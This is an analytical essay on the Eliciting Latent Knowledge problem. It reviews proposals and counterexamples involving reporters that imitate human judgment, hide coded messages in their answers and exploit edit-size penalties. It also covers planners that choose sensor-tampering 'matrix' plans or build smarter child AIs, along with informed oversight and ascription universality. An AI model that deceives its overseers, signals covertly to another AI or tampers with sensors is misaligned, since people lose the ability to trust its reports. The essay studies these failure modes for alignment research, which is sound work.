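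Answers can carry coded messages. If a reporter has two ways to word each answer, 20 answers can carry any of about a million messages without changing what any answer means. The reporter can also hide a message in its answers to questions that people are unsure about, by choosing "yes" or "no" to fit the message instead of the facts. The Alignment Research Center thought these channels were almost always available, so it gave only an honourable mention to proposals that left them open.

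The better proposals allowed only short answers, such as "yes" or "no", and checked the answers against one another. A reporter then has to encode its message in a complete, consistent and believable account of the world. This may be too difficult to compute, but the organisation's counterexample assumes that it isn't, because the world contains details that nothing else constrains, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. A reporter could encode its message by varying its description of those details.

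People can drop questions about the moon. But when they think tampering is possible, they also can't settle many questions about the vault from the video, including whether any tampering took place. Answers to that question are then as useful for sending messages as answers about the moon were. If the owner asked whether the camera was working, the reporter could use its answer to signal something else to the second AI, such as the voltage on a wire.

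### Compressing the predictor's state

Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and an entrant known only as "P" proposed putting another network, the compressor, between the predictor and the reporter. The compressor would shorten the predictor's state, keeping enough information for the reporter to answer a large set of questions but too little for anyone to reconstruct the video. The reporter then couldn't simulate a person watching the video, because it would never receive the video.

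The compressor, however, can simulate a person itself, work out what they would believe, and pass on only the answers that follow from those beliefs. This gives a shorter message than honest compression, because it leaves out everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people. Nobody can reconstruct the video from this message, and the reporter repeats whatever mistakes the simulated person made.

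The Alignment Research Center is less sure this is feasible. The simplest way to find the shortest message is to list every possible world and work out how a person would answer in each, which would take far too long. A bad compressor would need a quick approximation, and direct translation might be the best one available. The organisation expects the best compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

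### Editing what the predictor believes

The proposal that Abram Demski entered gives the owner knowledge that no video could supply. She starts with an ordinary case in which the diamond is safe, and asks what would follow if it weren't. Training then

1. finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter answer "no" when she asks whether the diamond is there,
2. recomputes everything in the predictor that depends on the changed variables,
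3. has the reporter answer other questions about the edited state, and
4. asks the owner whether those answers are plausible.

The owner knows that the diamond is missing in the edited case because she asked for that. If the reporter is a human simulator with no record of her request, it will answer as an uninformed person would after watching the predicted video. If the video still shows a diamond, the simulator will report one, and she can penalise the answer. Labels from a human operator gave her a similar advantage, but the operator had to think of a trick that worked. An edited case can be as complicated as the predictor can represent, and she will still know that the diamond is missing.

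For this to work, the smallest change has to be a change to the diamond. If the predictor represents the diamond through thousands of scattered variables, there may be no small edit that removes it. A bad reporter could offer a much smaller edit. It could treat one fixed part of the predictor's state as a signal, and simulate a person who has seen the video whenever that signal looks normal. If somebody has altered the signal, the reporter would decode the alteration as a description of the owner's request, and simulate a person who has seen the video and knows about the request.

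Editing the signal might mean changing three variables, while removing the diamond means changing 3,000, so a search for the smallest change will edit the signal. The reporter then gives sensible answers about a missing diamond in every edited case, but it is still a human simulator in ordinary cases.

Developers could try to destroy the coded message by adding a little random noise to the edited state before the reporter reads it. A reporter could preserve the message by repeating it in many places, but each copy makes the edit larger, so noise and a penalty on the size of the edit work better together than either does alone. The combination still fails if removing the diamond takes a bigger edit than writing all the copies.

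Developers could also have one reporter make the edit and another, trained separately, answer the questions. A message would then be useful only if both reporters used the same code, or if the second could work out the first's code. A compressor placed between the two might remove the message as irrelevant, unless the first reporter had hidden it in details that affect the prediction. None of these measures is guaranteed to block every message, but each makes sending one harder, which could be enough outside the worst case.

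### Growing a reporter with its predictor

Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and Oam Patel proposed starting with a predictor weak enough that direct translation is the simplest way to answer questions. Developers would then train a series of slightly stronger predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalise each reporter only for how much it differs from the previous one. Switching from translation to simulation always requires adding a model of a person. If each new predictor closely resembles the last, updating the translation should require a smaller change than adding that model, so the reporter should stay honest throughout the series.

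The Alignment Research Center connects this with a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system honest early in training will stay honest because becoming dishonest would require a bigger change.

The counterexample is a predictor that gradually acquires a second model of the world. In the Game of Life, one model might track individual cells and another might track moving objects, with no obvious intermediate model. The predictor could still change smoothly from one to the other by averaging their forecasts and slowly adjusting the weights. At first the new model might contribute only 1% of the forecast, but an honest reporter would immediately need a translation of the entire new model. If that translation is longer than a model of a person, the reporter would incur a smaller penalty by adding a simulation of the person instead.

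The predictor might have its own method for converting between the two models, which the reporter could reuse. The organisation replies that a predictor could improve its forecasts more by devoting the same capacity to the new model until that model replaced the old one.

This training probably produces a reporter that mixes two strategies. It might translate honestly when the predictor uses its older way of making predictions and simulate a person when the predictor uses the newer one. In the vault, it could be reliable about broken windows but not about corrupted memory. I think that is worse, in at least one respect, than a reporter that always simulates a person, because a long record of honest answers about windows would encourage the owner to trust it about memory.

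Other entrants instead proposed training on a series of increasingly careful human judgments, hoping the reporter would learn to extrapolate the trend. But the reporter could learn to imitate a judge somewhat more careful than any in the data, who could still miss some kinds of tampering. If each label also recorded how careful the judge was, developers could ask for a level of care far beyond the data. However, the reporter might have learned only how real judges produce labels, and no real judge is that careful.

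### Is simulating a person really cheaper?

Nearly all of these counterexamples depend on the assumption that simulating a person takes less description or computation than translating the predictor's beliefs. A simulator that is scrambled, sends coded messages or guesses hidden parts of a video does extra work. The counterexamples succeed if the gap is large enough that the simulator still takes less description or computation than translation.

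The best reason to accept the assumption is that the complexity of simulating a particular person is fixed, while the complexity of translating predictors has no obvious limit as they grow. The predictor also already models people, so a reporter that reused that model might add very little complexity. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translating existing networks is already complex, given how complicated their insides look.

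There are also reasons to doubt it. Christiano and colleagues say that the reporter seems typically to be much less complex than the predictor, and penalising reporters that work with many predictors is most promising in that case. Simulating a person also takes more computation once AI assistants help to produce the labels, because the reporter then has to simulate the best-informed people that a long process of assistance could produce. The Alignment Research Center accepts that such a simulator might be too slow or too complex to win, or might even answer every question correctly, but it wants an argument that this is so and that the training data would reveal the difference.

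For a question as concrete as where a diamond is, a short translation seems to me more likely than a short simulation of a team of experts. I am less confident about "the camera is working", which covers many physical arrangements. The answer could easily differ between questions within the same network, and nobody can settle it by argument alone.

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues thought that several of their penalties already dealt with the simplest version of the human simulator, and they no longer saw a clear fundamental obstacle. Christiano gave even odds that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. These were early guesses and are now mainly of historical interest. The approach that most excited the researchers was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent. Like mechanistic anomaly detection, it focuses on mechanism. The direct translator's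 answers are consistent because the predictor's beliefs are, whereas the simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that a person would accept. The researchers had no precise definition of a "reason" to build into training.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes that developers who had to use a powerful predictor at short notice could train many reporters with different combinations of penalties, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. If a reporter matches human answers in training and later reports something alarming that a person would have missed, it is probably not simulating a person, so its report deserves attention even when the other reporters disagree. This reasoning fails if developers reward reporters for being alarming or for disagreeing with one another.

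The advantage of this arrangement is that only one of the penalties has to work. But the penalties can fail together, so it gives less protection than the number of reporters suggests. If translation takes much more computation than simulation for a given predictor, every reporter may be some kind of simulator, and they will all report that the diamond is safe.

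## Predictors that stop tracking the real diamond

Even if one of these penalties works and training produces a perfect direct translator, the owner can use it to learn where the diamond is only if the predictor represents the diamond's location. A predictor can forecast the camera's picture accurately without representing that.

Adam Shimi makes this argument in the forum post *Is ELK enough? Diamond, Matrix and Child AI* (2022), which is based on joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles. He restricts it to cases where the diamond's position is unambiguous and the plan contains all the information needed to work it out, so neither a vague question nor missing evidence could explain a wrong answer.

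### Matrix plans

A matrix plan makes every sensor permanently show what it would have shown if the vault had done nothing, so the readings don't reveal the tampering. The name comes from the film *The Matrix*, whose characters live in a simulated world. The vault can do anything else under such a plan, as long as it never undoes the tampering. It might guard the diamond, hand it to a thief, or leave the doors open.

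The argument has four steps.

1. Once the plan has taken effect, every sensor shows the do-nothing feed and goes on showing it.
2. The real diamond therefore no longer affects any observation.
3. Training rewards the predictor only for forecasting observations, so it can stop tracking the real diamond. It still has to forecast the diamond in the feed, which behaves just as the real one would have if the vault had done nothing. The predictor already has a variable that behaves that way, and it reuses it.
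4. The predictor now has a single diamond variable, with the value "on the pedestal". When the owner asks whether the diamond is in the vault, the direct translator reads that variable and answers "yes", whatever has happened to the real diamond.

Shimi calls such a predictor lazy. He claims that lazy predictors are possible, accurate, and slightly more efficient than the alternative, but not that they are likely. ARC's worst-case rules require only that they be possible.

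The third step depends on which feed the plan sends to the screen. If the feed were a still image, a predictor that saves computation could store the image and might no longer have a diamond variable that could be misread. A do-nothing feed shows a moving scene with its own diamond, which obeys the usual rules about diamonds, so reusing the old variable is the natural shortcut.

The third step also departs from the test case in the ARC report. The predictor imagined by Christiano and colleagues infers all its variables, so it always has a belief about the real diamond if that is one of them. A lazy predictor infers only what the video depends on. Let r be the state of the real diamond and f the state of the diamond in the feed. For any matrix plan,

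P(video | plan) = Σ P(r | plan) × P(f) × P(video | f), summed over r and f,
= Σ P(f) × P(video | f), summed over f alone.

The probabilities of r add up to 1, so r drops out. A predictor that never computes it gives exactly the same forecast.

### Two plans and two predictors

Take two plans that begin with the same steps and put every sensor on the do-nothing feed. Under the first, the vault then keeps its doors bolted, and the diamond stays where it is. Under the second, the vault opens the doors, and a thief carries the diamond away. Nobody would have come if the vault had done nothing, so the feed shows a diamond in both cases. One predictor has separate variables for the real diamond and the one in the feed, while the other has a single variable. Both keep back a 1% chance that the video will show an empty pedestal. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

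| | Doors stay bolted | Thief takes the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Two variables: real diamond | In the vault | Gone |
| Two variables: diamond in the feed | On the pedestal | On the pedestal |
| One variable: diamond | On the pedestal | On the pedestal |
| Chance of a diamond on screen, according to either predictor | 99% | 99% |
| Loss of either predictor | 0.01 nats | 0.01 nats |
| Direct translation from two variables | "Yes" | "No" |
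| Direct translation from one variable | "Yes" | "Yes" |

Loss is measured in nats, the unit based on the natural logarithm. The two predictors have the same loss on both plans, and would on any further matrix plans, so no amount of video data could favour the one with two variables. The last row is wrong in one case out of two, although the translator has made no mistake.

### A feed that sometimes fails

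This tie depends on the feed being perfect. Suppose that after a theft the feed cuts out in 5% of runs, and the camera shows the empty pedestal. The one-variable predictor still assigns a 1% probability to an empty pedestal, so each failure adds ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, to its loss. Averaged over all runs of the theft plan, the added loss is 0.05 × ln 100, or about 0.23 nats per run, so training now rewards tracking the real diamond.

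Tracking the diamond reduces the loss by less than 0.23 nats, though. A two-variable predictor that has learned the failure rate assigns the empty pedestal a 5% probability, but it can't predict which runs will fail, so it still loses about 0.20 nats a run. The one-variable predictor loses 0.24 when successful runs are included, so the reduction is about 0.04. It approaches the full amount only if the failures are predictable, for example because the thief always trips over the same cable.

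A lazy predictor could also reduce its loss without tracking anything. If the two plans are equally common, it can give every matrix plan a 2.5% chance of an empty pedestal, and its loss will be less than 0.02 nats per run higher than the two-variable predictor's. These plans may also be rare. If the theft plan makes up one training case in 10,000, reducing the loss by 0.04 nats on each theft case lowers the average by four millionths of a nat. That still favours the two-variable predictor, but the network could easily reduce its loss more by using the capacity for something else.

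Even a large reward would not make the predictor track everything the owner might ask about. To forecast the failures, it must track whether the pedestal is empty. It still need not track whether the diamond is in the thief's pack or already out of the country, because that makes no difference to the picture.

The matrix argument doesn't require the false feed to last forever, even though permanence is part of the definition. If the predictor only forecasts 60 minutes of video, nothing that happens after the sixtieth minute affects its loss, so a false feed that lasts an hour has the same effect on training as a permanent one. With a longer forecast, the real diamond would affect the loss again if the tampering ended within the forecast period, but not if it never ended.

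### Asking about the sensors instead

To fix this without changing the predictor, Shimi proposes that the owner also ask whether anything has tampered with the sensors, or whether the vault's AI is now in a simulation. He expects a perfect translator to give the true answer for every matrix plan.

A lazy predictor must compute what the plan does before it can take its shortcut. The correct forecast for the theft plan is a diamond, but for the same theft without sensor tampering it is an empty pedestal. Tampering is the only difference between the plans, so a predictor that gets both right must detect it somewhere in its computation. It must also determine that the tampering will last. If the fake feed ended after 50 minutes of a 60-minute video, the predictor would have to track the real diamond to forecast the last ten. Christiano and colleagues rely on a similar point in their Bayes net,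 where tampering that explains the forecast has to appear somewhere in the joint distribution.

Even if the predictor represents the tampering somewhere in its computation, a reporter could miss it. The predictor might detect the tampering early on, discard the rest of the plan, and run its ordinary model of the vault as if the plan had been to do nothing. It would then generate the video from the same state it would reach for a plan that really did nothing. A reporter that branches off just before the video is generated would find no sign of tampering, because the predictor would already have used and discarded that information. The reporter therefore needs to read the earlier stages too.

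The wording of the question also matters. The owner should ask whether the picture on the screen comes from the room, rather than whether the camera works, because a program can replace the footage on its way to the screen while the camera still works. If the answer is "no", she has to reject the plan without learning whether the diamond is safe, so she rejects both the first and second plans in the table. She loses little by this, since few good plans for guarding a diamond require blinding every sensor permanently.

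She could also add a last step to the proposed plan, in which a technician replaces the camera, and ask the predictor for the new video. With a working camera at the end, this is no longer a matrix plan, and an accurate forecast again depends on whether the diamond is still there. The test works without a reporter, but only if the last step would restore the view. If the vault is set up to intercept every replacement camera, the longer plan is still a matrix plan, and the predictor can still forecast the video without tracking the diamond.

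Shimi is troubled that even with a perfect translator and a plain question about a physical object, the owner needed a second question before she could trust the answer to the first. There may be many such cases, each with its own question, and he suspects that the question about tampering could also fail if the plan were to build a more capable AI.

### What the guarantee is worth

In the discussion of *Is ELK enough?*, one reader objected that none of this breaks ARC's guarantee. The guarantee covers only what the predictor knows, so it permits a false "yes" from a lazy predictor, which doesn't know where the diamond is. The lazy predictor also fails the informal criteria for knowledge, since the theft makes no difference to its loss. The reader added that an AI can't exploit a fact it doesn't know, so it couldn't use the diamond's whereabouts in a treacherous turn (a switch from good behaviour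 to bad once the AI can get away with it). The reader therefore asked how these stories would end in disaster.

The objection is right about the guarantee, but this shouldn't reassure the owner, because in the SmartVault the planner would do the harm, not the predictor. With a lazy predictor, every matrix plan produces a picture of a diamond and a "yes" about the diamond. The plan to bolt the doors in the first example had only a 92% chance of ending with a diamond on the screen. A matrix plan with a 99% chance would score higher on both the picture and the honest answer to the owner's first question, so the search would still select tampering.

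The owner can lose the diamond even if no part of the system is trying to remove it. Once the feed is in place, a plan that fights off thieves scores no better than one that ignores them, so the search does not favor the plan that protects the diamond. The harm comes from neglect, which the guarantee was not written to prevent. Shimi answered the objection similarly, by separating the planner from the predictor. He added that the predictor could in principle infer what was happening if necessary.

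A predictor may not represent everything it could work out. The lazy predictor receives the whole plan, including the step in which the doors open. It could compute the theft with the rules it uses for ordinary burglaries, but it doesn't because the result wouldn't change the video. A guarantee about what the predictor could work out would protect the owner here, but it would be much harder to state. A capable system could work out a great many things given enough time, and ARC requires a solution to run about as fast as the original predictor. Tracking the diamond with one extra variable would take little compute, but nobody can list in advance all the variables an owner might need.

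It is also unclear whether "yes" is the honest answer. Friedl and colleagues describe honesty as always attainable, even for an agent that knows little, but they assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the environment. The one-variable predictor violates this assumption. Its probability that the real diamond is in the vault is undefined, so their definition does not determine which answer would be honest.

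The fourth step of the matrix argument assumes that the translator will read the reused variable as the real diamond. In ordinary cases it should. After the tampering, however, the variable carries information about the feed and none about the pedestal, so a translator that followed the change would answer that the predictor has no belief about the real diamond. The owner could then reject the plan. But it is hard to train a translator to give that answer. If the variable meant the real diamond in every case she labelled, a reporter that always reads it that way makes no errors in training, so it never learns when to stop reading it that way.

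### What trained networks keep

Whether real predictors would be lazy is partly an empirical question, and there is some evidence on what networks represent beyond their immediate task.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) treats the lazy case as something to avoid. It describes test problems in which a sensor can report success although the real outcome was a failure. The researchers wanted the hidden fact to have "rich downstream structure", so that a model would need fairly complex computation starting from that fact to predict the text that follows. A matrix plan removes this structure completely. The researchers also wanted to avoid a sensor that reads "safe" if either the diamond is safe or somebody has tampered, because a model that has already established the tampering can predict the reading without considering the diamond. They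 thought the richer structure was realistic and might be necessary for some detection methods, but warned that the idea might not fully make sense and that they had struggled to explain it in person.

The best evidence that networks economise in this way comes from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained networks on transcripts of Othello, in which two different positions can allow the same next moves. The networks learned to propose legal moves around 90% of the time or better. When one was trained further to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the right one. The network was recovering "enough of" the board to work out what could come next. A predictor could similarly keep only enough of the vault to work out the video.

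Vafa and colleagues also measured the effect in five kinds of network. They gave every board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained each network briefly on a few labelled games, and then had it label the rest. A network that relies on board positions should give the same label to games that reach the same position (the first measure) and often give different labels to games that don't (the second). On the second measure, where 1 is a perfect score, a transformer (the design behind most language models) scored 0.84 with no earlier training on Othello and 0.62 after it. Its score on the first measure stayed at about 0.70. Learning to predict moves had made it more likely to treat different boards alike. After the same training, the other four designs also scored lower on the second measure, but they scored higher on the first. All five were more likely to confuse two boards if both allowed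 the same next moves.

A model can predict accurately without recovering the law behind what it predicts. A transformer trained on ten million simulated sequences of planetary orbits predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it to output the force of gravity on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the law every time.

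These tests show how a network extrapolates after more training, which is weaker evidence about what its internal state contains. A direct translator needs the fact to be in that state, whether or not the network would use it for a new task. The earlier Othello experiment, in which editing the colour of a piece inside a network changed its moves, suggests that the state can contain much of the board. The two findings are compatible if the network represents many squares well but is less reliable on those that don't affect the next move.

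Other experiments show that networks can retain information they don't need for the next prediction. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) trained small transformers on sequences from processes with known hidden states. One process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both, so the first bit doesn't help predict the second but does help predict the third. An ideal observer would remember the first bit, and the transformer retained it too. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between an ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions.

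For the vault, this suggests that a predictor would keep tracking the real diamond through a temporary blackout, because the diamond will matter to its predictions when the picture returns. It doesn't suggest the same for a matrix plan. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) gives the strongest form of the theory, which is that a transformer minimising its loss on the next token must represent the probabilities of every possible future sequence. The paper's evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial processes, which can't establish this for a model of a real building. Even if it holds, every future observation has the same probability under both plans in the table, so a model could represent the two plans identically and still meet the requirement.

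Shai and colleagues also found that they could not read the ideal observer's beliefs about the three-bit process from the network's last layer. They had to read all the layers together, because the network could merge states with the same next prediction before producing its output. This is a small version of the problem with the question about tampering, and another reason not to attach a reporter only to the final stage.

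Predictors may be less lazy in practice than the argument allows, for two reasons. A developer who trains on ordinary plans, with at most obvious tampering, gives the predictor many cases in which the real diamond matters and few or none in which it doesn't. It would learn to update its diamond variable after a theft, and nothing would teach it to stop when every sensor reading is false. Skipping the update might also save no computation, since a standard transformer does the same amount of arithmetic on any two inputs of the same length.

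But the same training might leave the predictor unable to forecast what a matrix plan does. If it wrongly predicted an empty pedestal, the planner would reject the plan and the problem would not arise. The dangerous predictor is one that can recognise a kind of tampering it has never encountered and forecast the picture correctly. The Othello, orbit and three-bit experiments can't show whether such a predictor would still track the diamond, because their sensors never stopped depending on the facts they measured.

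## Plans whose maker knows more than the predictor

A lazy predictor has to recognise a matrix plan before it can stop tracking the real diamond, so asking about tampering can expose the plan. In *Is ELK enough?*, Shimi describes a second kind of plan for which that question may fail too.

### The child AI

The plan builds another AI, which Shimi calls a child AI, and this child is strictly smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't work out exactly what the child will do, but it can work out that the camera will show the diamond on its pedestal, just as it would have if the vault had done nothing. Shimi compares this to playing chess against the champion Magnus Carlsen, whose next move you probably can't predict even though you can predict that you will lose.

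The child might keep the picture normal by guarding the diamond, or it might take the diamond and fake the feed. Let c be a course of action that the child could take. The predictor's forecast is

P(video | plan) = Σ P(c | plan) × P(video | c), summed over every c.

If every course of action c leads to the same video, P(video | c) is 1 for that video in every term, and the sum is 1 whatever the values of P(c | plan). A predictor can therefore predict the video without computing those values, which include the chance that the child will tamper with the sensors.

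To be accurate on Matrix plans, a predictor had to detect the tampering. In the child-AI case, it only has to infer that the plan builds a child and that the child will keep the picture normal.

Suppose the plan contains enough evidence to put the chance of a faked feed at 40%, a number invented for illustration. The owner asks a perfect direct translator whether anything will tamper with the sensors.

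| What the predictor does | Its probability of tampering | Answer to a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates what the child might do | 40% | "No", as its best guess |
| Stops modelling the vault once the child exists | None | Nothing in its state supports an answer |
| Reuses its ordinary model of the vault | About 0% | "No" |

The first predictor can't predict what the child will do, and the owner can find that out by asking for a probability. The third predictor worries Shimi. Its forecast comes from its old model of the diamond and the room, in which the camera works normally. He thinks it plausible that the translator would give the wrong answer, though less obvious than in the matrix case.

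You expect Carlsen to win because he is much better than you and wants to win. If he wanted to encourage a beginner, he might lose on purpose. The predictor likewise needs some reason to expect a normal picture, and the obvious one is a belief about the child's goal. But the predictor can make the same forecast whether the child wants the diamond to be safe or wants the screen to show a diamond, and training on video gives it little reason to work out which.

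### Ever more general questions

Shimi expects another question to expose the plan, such as whether it builds a child AI that could tamper with the sensors. The predictor's shortcut requires some information about what the child might do, so that information should be somewhere in the predictor's computation.

The owner now needs three questions to learn about one diamond, and she couldn't trust the first answer until she knew of every further case. Shimi leaves the next case as an exercise. It could be a plan that pays a contractor, who then builds the AI somewhere else. The owner could ask whether the plan will lead anyone to build such an AI, but a different plan might instead attract the attention of an existing AI.

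Two examples are weak evidence that the series never ends, and Shimi doesn't claim to have shown the problem is impossible. In each of his cases, asking some question seems to reveal what is wrong. But under ARC's worst-case rules, the builder would have to show that the list of questions was complete.

The owner might avoid the list by asking one general question about causes: "Will the screen show a diamond because the diamond is on the pedestal and the camera is recording it?" She would then reject any plan unless the reporter gave a probability close to 100%. The question doesn't mention false feeds, child AIs or contractors, so she doesn't have to think of them in advance. The first predictor in the table would give a probability of 60% at most, so she would reject the plan.

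This seems to end the series for predictors that track their own uncertainty. It doesn't end it for the predictor that reuses its ordinary model, because in that model the camera really is recording the diamond. The reporter would have to notice that the forecast depended on an earlier conclusion about the child. So with the general question, the owner doesn't have to imagine every trick, but the reporter must still recognise when the predictor's variables no longer describe the real room.

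If the predictor can't tell whether a child will guard the diamond or fake the picture, the owner has to reject helpful children along with harmful ones. This is a bigger drawback if most good plans involve building something more capable than the predictor.

In the discussion of the post, the reader who had defended ARC's guarantee asked how the child came to exist and why an AI with an honest reporter hadn't applied safety techniques when building it. The owner could require any child to have its own reporter. But a planner scored only on the picture gets no credit for including one, and somebody would have to solve ELK again for a smarter system.

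### What a planner can know

The same reader asked what the planner was and how it was trained. The reader thought a planner separate from the predictor was obviously doomed in a worst-case analysis, because the planner "knows" how and why it chose a sequence of actions, while the predictor sees only the actions.

Plagiarism creates the same imbalance. A writer who copies a story from an obscure book in a library of a million knows where it came from. Someone who has only the story might have to search the whole library to find the source.

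Another participant asked why the planner would be under any pressure to deceive the predictor if it chose a plan that an honest reporter approved. The first participant replied by asking where the plans came from. A planner that proposes many plans and carries out one the reporter approves may still know something about that plan that the predictor doesn't.

The severity of this problem depends on the planner. The brute-force search that Christiano and colleagues imagine has no model of why a plan works. If the predictor doesn't predict that a trick will fake the picture, the trick doesn't raise the plan's score, so the search doesn't favor plans that include it.

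The search can still go wrong by favouring plans that the predictor overrates. Suppose 1,000 plans each have an 80% chance of keeping the diamond safe, and the predictor's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The highest estimate will average about 90%, although the chosen plan is no better than the others. No part of the system contains the information that this estimate is too high, so a reporter cannot reveal it.

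A learned planner can have knowledge the predictor lacks. For example, if developers train it on what the real camera shows, it might learn that overheating a certain chip freezes the picture. The predictor might treat the heat as harmless and expect the bolted doors to keep the diamond safe. An honest reporter attached to the predictor would then say that the diamond was safe and the camera was working, even though the planner chose the plan because it would freeze the picture.

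### Three ways to connect the planner and the reporter

The reader who raised the plagiarism problem usually imagined a single network that does most of its computation in shared layers, with three small heads branching off. One head predicts observations and learns from recorded data, one plans and learns from human feedback, and one is the reporter. The hope is that nearly all the relevant knowledge is in the shared layers, where the reporter can read it. For more assurance, developers could also give the reporter the planner head's activations, weights and outputs.

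| Design | What the reporter can read | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate planner | The predictor's beliefs about the plan | The planner's reasons for choosing it |
| Shared layers with three heads | Whatever the shared layers compute | Anything the planner works out in its own head |
| Shared layers, with the planner's head open to the reporter | The planner's activations, weights and outputs as well | The meaning of information it hasn't learned to interpret |

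The other participant objected that in ARC's diagram, the part of the network that infers what is happening takes the complete sequence of actions as input, so it was unclear how a planner could branch off from that part to choose the actions. The reply was that the network could accept a list of actions of any length. Given an empty list, the planner's head would propose the first action. The network would add that action to the list and process the new list to choose the next one. The same layers would then help both to choose the plan and to predict its results.

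In this arrangement, raters would use the reporter to understand a plan's likely consequences before judging it, and their judgments would train the planner. If the reporter can read the planner's reasons, raters can penalise a plan that works by freezing the camera's picture. But if the reporter can read only the predictor's beliefs, raters may reward that plan because it appears to rely on bolted doors.

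Shimi accepted that his examples wouldn't really apply to a network in which the reporter had access to the planner. He then described his post as "basically a hardness result for ELK when you don't have access to the planner", and pointed out that the ARC report hadn't said developers need such access. In his view, developers must either ensure they can always train or observe the planner, or deal with the series of questions. Whether they can observe it depends on the architecture and on how early the people working on alignment get involved.

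Reading the planner may help less when its plan is to build a child AI. If a planner knows how to freeze the picture, the reporter has a specific fact to find. But a planner might choose to build a child only because it expects the picture to look right, which the predictor expects too. Reading the planner would then reveal why it chose the child, but not whether the child will fake the picture, because the planner hasn't worked that out either.

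### Informed oversight

The demand that an overseer know whatever the overseen system knows is older than ELK. Paul Christiano had studied it as the problem of informed oversight, in which someone has to evaluate an action chosen by an agent that may know more about the action than they do. His first example was an AI that must produce original art for an overseer who can't tell original work from a copy. A later example with higher stakes was an agent that defends a computer system from attackers.

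*Informed oversight* states the requirement in terms of two agents. Agent A produces an output y, whose true value is U(y), and agent B gives it a rating, B(y). The rating should be an efficient estimate of U(y) from A's perspective, which roughly means that A shouldn't know anything that makes the rating predictably too high or too low. A high originality rating for plagiarized work fails this test, because the plagiarist knows that he copied it.

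One attempted solution lets B see A's thought processes as well as its output, much as the third design lets the reporter read the planner. But B then has to understand something about how A thinks. For the vault, this is a second translation problem, and a human simulator could again pass in training, this time by giving the reasons a person would infer from the plan.

### Ascription universality

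Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) tries to define when an overseer knows enough. A question-answering system is "ascription universal" if, given suitable resources, it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. Christiano calls the definition preliminary.

The first step is to decide what each system believes. An observer can ask the overseer and accept its answers. The planner may not answer questions, so the observer has to ascribe beliefs to it, for example by checking how its behaviour depends on the facts. If the planner would have chosen a different plan had the chip not frozen the picture, the observer can say that it knows about the chip. Christiano doesn't choose a single correct method for ascribing beliefs, so the overseer has to do at least as well as the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe to the planner.

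"Better informed" can't mean more accurate on every question. Even someone who learns a true fact will almost certainly change some beliefs in the wrong direction. The definition instead takes the viewpoint of a third party, such as the owner. Let E be her expectation, E₁ the overseer's and E₂ the one ascribed to the planner. The overseer dominates the planner if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

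E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

For the vault, let X be 1 if the diamond is safe and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the owner learns that the overseer puts the chance of safety at 90% and the planner puts it at 20%. If the overseer dominates the planner, she should still put it at 90%. If the planner's 20% would make her less confident, she thinks the planner may have information that the overseer lacks.

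Domination would justify using the overseer's ratings to choose plans. If the planner picks a plan because it has a higher rating than another, the overseer expects the chosen plan to turn out better. Under domination, the owner trusts the overseer's expectation over the planner's and her own, so she should expect the same.

In the comments on his post, Christiano gives the example of a computation that proposes a computer with a hidden backdoor for an attacker. If the backdoor will work, a universal overseer will know about it. He accepts that the computation might sometimes succeed by luck, by making an assumption that the overseer considers silly but that turns out to be right. Searching through many computations could find a lucky one, so he suggests that the overseer dominate the whole process, including the search. In the example of the 1,000 plans, such an overseer would take the selection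 into account and lower the winning estimate from 90% to about 80%.

Christiano distinguishes two versions of the problem. In the idealised version, the overseer can't look inside the computation it has to match, and its resources depend only on that computation's complexity. This resembles overseeing a separate planner, and could require an enormous search through the computations the planner might have performed. In the practical version, the overseer uses the computation as a hint, for example by sharing weights and activations with it throughout training. This resembles the designs with shared layers. Christiano doesn't expect a practical version to be universal unless its idealised counterpart is. He also thought none of his practical suggestions was plausibly universal without additional mechanisms.

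### Systems that build other systems

Christiano wants the overseer to be more powerful, if only slightly, than the computation it oversees. The child AI case fails this standard from the start, because the overseer relies on a predictor less capable than the child. If a plan adds a smarter system, the overseer has to improve as well.

Christiano considered a similar case, in which a reasoner f designs a new reasoner g. People trust g because they trust f, and f trusts g. An overseer that dominates f learns why f expects g to work, and can use that knowledge when it tries to understand g. Christiano was tentatively optimistic about this case, and worried much more about opaque computations that work well in practice for reasons nobody can explain.

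His optimism is reasonable if the planner f designed its child g deliberately and could justify each part of the design. It is less reasonable if f chose g because similar children had always produced normal pictures. The overseer could then learn everything f believed about g and still not know what g would do.

A designer can also know more than the system it builds. Suppose a planner builds a machine that follows a fixed list of steps, one of which disconnects the camera. The machine does not know what that step does, so an overseer that knew only what the machine knew could miss the tampering. To address such gaps, *Nuances with ascription universality* suggests ascribing beliefs to a system partly by looking at the beliefs of any systems that helped to create it. Adding this to the definition need not be difficult, but applying it to the vault would require access to the planner. With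 a child AI, the owner would also need to know what the child will believe once it is running, but the child does not yet have an internal state for a reporter to read when the owner is deciding whether to approve the plan.

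## Predictors that suspect they are in a simulation

A predictor that forecasts a fake camera feed usually still models a real room behind the camera. It predicts that a program will put a false picture on the owner's screen, and a direct translator could report this to her. A different problem arises if the predictor assigns some probability to the past footage, the proposed plan and the future footage it has to forecast all being part of a simulation, with no building or diamond behind them.

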